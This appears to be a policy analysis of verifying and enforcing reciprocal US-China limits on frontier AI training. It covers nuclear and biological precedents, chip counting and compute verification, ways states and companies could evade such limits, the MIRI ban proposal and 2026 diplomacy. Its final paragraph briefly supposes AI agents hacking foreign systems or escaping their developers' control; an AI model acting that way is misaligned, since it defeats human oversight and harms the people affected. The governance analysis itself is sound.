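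False alarms are the opposite danger. Suppose China breaks its promise in 10 of every 100 review periods, and reviews catch 80 percent of real breaches but also raise an alarm in 10 percent of the periods when China has complied. Officials would see eight real alarms and nine false ones. If every alarm ended the limit at once, the limit would end because of a false alarm more often than not. The rule should therefore give the rival a chance to explain first.

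A reciprocal rule also gives the rival a reason to comply, but only if it would dislike seeing the other country's limit lifted. Chinese leaders might accept a limit to keep the American one in place if they fear faster American progress. If they mainly want to spread AI through their own economy, the threat to lift the American limit may not influence them much.

### What happened when the superpowers stopped

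The Soviet Union had just finished a series of nuclear tests when it announced, on 31 March 1958, that it would hold no more if the West also stopped. The United States and Britain completed their own tests first and stopped when talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. The Soviets tested twice more in early November, then stopped as well. All three countries did this without a treaty or inspectors. President Eisenhower had offered to extend the American halt a year at a time, and at the end of 1959 he declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice before resuming.

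The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and it tested a bomb two days later. In just over two months it exploded about 50 devices, including the largest in history. The United States held an underground test within two weeks of the first Soviet test but didn't begin a large series in the atmosphere until April 1962. In 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow.

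This case is the closest of these to a voluntary pause between AI rivals, and the way it ended is worrying because a country could use an AI pause to buy chips, prepare data and design its next model, then start training the day the pause ended. Violations of an AI pause would also be harder to detect. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere spreads fallout across borders, while a training run only gives off heat and uses a lot of electricity. Even in 1958, the pause didn't stop the smallest experiments. American scientists at Los Alamos carried out dozens with nuclear yields so small that their government didn't count them as tests.

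The ban on biological weapons shows what can happen when nobody checks compliance. President Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, and the treaty banning them, opened for signature in 1972, did not provide for inspections. The Soviet government soon set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and hid much of the weapons work. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992, after a senior scientist had defected. Ken Alibek, once the programme's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might therefore have helped both countries, by exposing the Soviet programme and by showing that the American one had ended.

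AI research resembles this case because the same site can be used for both permitted and forbidden work. A laboratory that designs vaccines can also design weapons, just as a data centre that serves customers can train a forbidden model. But a rival could gain much more from a secret lead in AI than Moscow gained from biological weapons.

The American nuclear test moratorium of 1992 lasted far longer than the earlier one. Mikhail Gorbachev had suspended Soviet tests in October 1991. A year later President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed a law that stopped American tests for nine months, allowed a few more for limited purposes, and banned them after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. Bill Clinton extended the halt even after China tested in October 1993. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, which met the law's condition, but the United States still didn't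 resume testing. Trump said in October 2025 that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said they would involve no nuclear explosions.

The 1992 law was a reciprocal rule, and its history shows that a country released from a limit can still choose to observe it. The United States had already conducted more than 1,000 tests and was learning to replace them with computer simulation, so it lost little by waiting. Stopping also preserved its advantage over countries with less test data. A country leading in AI would find it harder to wait, because its rival can keep closing the gap by copying.

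### What inspectors could check in AI

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Some of this equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced a determined attacker, so a government that wants a rule next year may not be able to rely on it.

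Large runs are easier to find because they need so many chips. The table shows what a six-month run requires if Nvidia H100 chips work at 40 percent of their top speed and use 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling.

| Size of run, in operations | H100 chips | Power | How it would look from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 160,000 | 220 megawatts | A very large site with its own power lines and cooling plant |
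| 10^26 | 16,000 | 22 megawatts | An ordinary large data centre |
| 10^25 | 1,600 | 2 megawatts | Part of a commercial data centre |
| 10^24 | 160 | 0.2 megawatts | A room in an office building |

Satellites can find the site in the top row and probably the one below it, but they can't see what the chips are computing, so inspectors would also have to count chips. Few factories can make advanced ones, so production and sales records give a reasonable start, and location checks could help trace exports. Smuggled chips and those made in China are harder to count. The Institute for Progress expected China to add the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s in 2026, counting both. If American officials missed a tenth of them, the uncounted chips would be enough for a 10^27-operation run in six months, provided China could also hide the power supply or spread the work over several sites.

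If a developer declares a run, inspectors can check that it did what it claimed. The developer saves copies of the model as training proceeds, along with the data used between one copy and the next. Inspectors pick some of these segments at random, repeat the computation and compare the results. If a fraction f of the segments is false and they check n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

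1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 percent of the records from a declared run are false and inspectors check 50 at random, they have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one false record. But this method can show only that the declared run was reported honestly. It can't reveal another run on chips that inspectors don't know about, which is why the count of chips matters so much.

No one has a comparable way to verify algorithms. A country can run experiments too small to notice and discover a method that halves the compute needed for a given model. Stolen weights are also nearly impossible to detect once a rival has them, since it can run the model on chips it uses for other work. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because much of its compute goes into having the model produce answers.

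Inspection can also expose a company's secrets. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. Ding found that more complex technologies required closer cooperation and more trust, because each country risked revealing sensitive information. A Chinese monitoring device inside an American data centre would raise the same problem. Its designers would have to prove to sceptical engineers that it reported the size of a training run and nothing about the method.

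### A reciprocal rule, and how to cheat it

An American law along these lines might contain five clauses:

1. For six months, no developer may train a model with more than 10^27 operations in the United States or on computers it rents abroad. The total includes reinforcement learning and the compute behind any model whose weights or outputs the developer used.
2. Thirty days before the six months end, the Commerce Department publishes a finding on China's conduct, after hearing from the intelligence agencies.
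3. China passes if it has adopted a binding limit no higher than the American one, has declared every data centre with more than 10,000 advanced chips and every run above 10^25 operations, and has answered questions about suspicious sites.
4. If China passes, the limit continues for six months. If it fails, the limit ends on the review date. If officials find strong evidence of a breach sooner, they ask Beijing for an explanation and may end the limit after 30 days.
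5. Duties to test models, secure them and report incidents apply whatever China does.

The last clause keeps precautions that protect Americans from American models in force even after a Chinese breach. These precautions use up little of the lead, so there is little reason to make them depend on what China does.

The third clause requires declarations because a shared ceiling alone would take years to constrain China. The largest Chinese training runs use about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fiftieth of the 10^27 limit. They would reach it in about 2.4 years if they grew fivefold a year, and in about 3.6 years if they grew threefold. Until then, China could keep a promise to stay below the limit without slowing down, and catch up while American companies waited.

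Congress could instead cap growth, for example by allowing each country to double its largest training run every year. This would bind both countries at once but preserve the American advantage, so Beijing might reject it for the same reason Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan. The sample rule avoids locking in that advantage, but only by letting China narrow it. Washington could set the limit above what its companies planned for the next six months, but then the limit would not restrain anyone.

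Companies could get round the rule too. They might finish a huge run just before the law took effect, or train several specialised models just under the limit and use them together. They could also spend more compute on running a finished model for longer on each problem. Counting the compute used to train the earlier models a model was built from, as the first clause does, would stop developers from evading the limit by splitting one run into stages, but it wouldn't prevent the other methods.

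China could pass a law and not enforce it, or declare only the sites American satellites had already found and keep a reserve of chips elsewhere. It could also spend the six months preparing a large training run to start when they ended, as the Soviets prepared their nuclear tests before September 1961. American companies could do the same. Raising the limit in steps after a failed review, rather than removing it all at once, would make such preparation less valuable.

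American officials could also manipulate the test. A president who dislikes the limit can find that China failed, while one who wants a trade deal can find that it passed, and the evidence may be secret in either case. An independent panel with access to the intelligence could publish its own conclusion. Congress must also decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. If the limit ends whenever there is doubt, it will probably end at its first review, because nobody can prove that China has no hidden training run. Keeping the limit despite doubt gives China more room to cheat. That risk is easier to accept with a modest six-month limit, since officials can correct a mistake before a lead of six to ten months is gone, but it is much more dangerous with a complete halt to training.

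### A joint ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone, has drafted a much stricter joint rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Owners would have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s at a declared and monitored site. People could keep using existing AI models.

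At 40 percent of top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to complete a 10^24-operation run, so a group with an unmonitored cluster of that size couldn't get far by compute alone. A low limit also leaves a margin for error. If a country hid 1,600 chips for six months, it could complete a run of 10^25 operations, about half the size of the largest Chinese runs so far. Under a 10^27 limit, by contrast, a small breach would produce a model at the frontier.

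But the margin shrinks as methods improve. If each operation became three times as effective every year, a training run of 10^24 operations in five years' time would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10^26 today. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would make training more efficient or verification harder. This ban is the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because a few people can do such research with a small computer, and inspectors would have to rely on interviews, informants and intelligence to find it. Scientists who obeyed the ban would also have to give up research with many harmless uses.

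The agreement would end frontier training, because its ceiling is about a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5. Someone who believes that superintelligence would probably be fatal would want this, and would consider being deceived little worse than having no agreement, because an unrestrained race would end in the same disaster. Someone who thinks the danger is modest would see a country giving up most of its AI progress in return for a promise it could only partly check. Scher and colleagues consider the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist.

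Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, argue that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that a broad AI agreement is likely until the major powers have a similar understanding of what a stable balance would be. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, also in Hatz's review, would give countries an incentive to join. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and together deny essential inputs such as chips to countries that stayed out. China might join to get the chips, but if it refused, the scheme would amount to member countries imposing export controls on it.

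### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Neither government accepted a limit on its AI developers in their 2026 talks. During Trump's visit to China in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments would discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cites Reuters, the talks on AI were coordinated mainly by trade negotiators, whereas the previous round was run more like a diplomatic and scientific exchange. Trade negotiators meet often, which helps keep the talks going. But the arrangement also puts AI safety alongside tariffs and chip limits, so a dispute over either could interrupt the AI talks.

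Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the clearest result. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets beside the Chinese one, contains the same two commitments. The governments differ over the name. Washington said both had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while Beijing said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

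Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, they had held one session by the end of September and planned another before the end of November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each country would have to tell the other. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might qualify, or Washington might treat it as a private company's problem.

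Bessent has described a more ambitious agenda than the agreed texts do. He suggested protocols for uncontrollable agents and for keeping cyber and biological weapons skills from non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he said on 10 November he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This exchange needs no verification and would make a later reciprocal testing rule easier to write, because officials could compare what each country's tests require.

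Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an "action plan" for relations as a whole. According to Global Times (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but this was his own statement, not a joint one. The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI.

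The next day two American announcements went further. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring in the interview to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and the second phrase would cover far fewer decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it at the time.

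Even a written version would be very hard to verify. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation within two seconds is involved in the decision, but a foreign inspector can't tell whether the officer thought about it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its enemies, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine. By late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

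Trump made the other announcement himself, telling reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, with no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This is consistent with his Shenzhen speech if he objects to worldwide institutions but not to a deal between two leaders. China's foreign ministry instead wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and treats the American dialogue as one of several others, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

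| Subject | What both governments have confirmed | What one government has announced |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Talks on risks and benefits | Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods |
| Incidents | A communication channel | No public definition of an incident |
| Military decisions | No joint text | Bessent says the presidents agreed to keep humans involved |
| Limits on AI | No joint text | Trump promises "joint guardrails"; Xi calls for human control |

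Relations have since become more strained. The new American rule on chips and remote access took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), and Beijing called it "economic coercion". WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reported that on 30 November Washington warned American companies that doing business in China had become riskier, and that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "malicious smearing". Military contacts continued. Officers met in Washington and Shanghai in November to discuss crises and unsafe encounters, but work on a memorandum about preventing accidents was slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

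Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Even without settling anything about limits, they could make the incident channel useful there by agreeing that each government will warn the other within, say, 72 hours when an AI agent from its territory breaks into systems in the other country or escapes its developer's control. Each could check part of this promise itself, because the victims of an attack would usually know that something had happened. If one country kept quiet about attacks the other had already traced, that would also be an early sign of how it might treat a limit on training.
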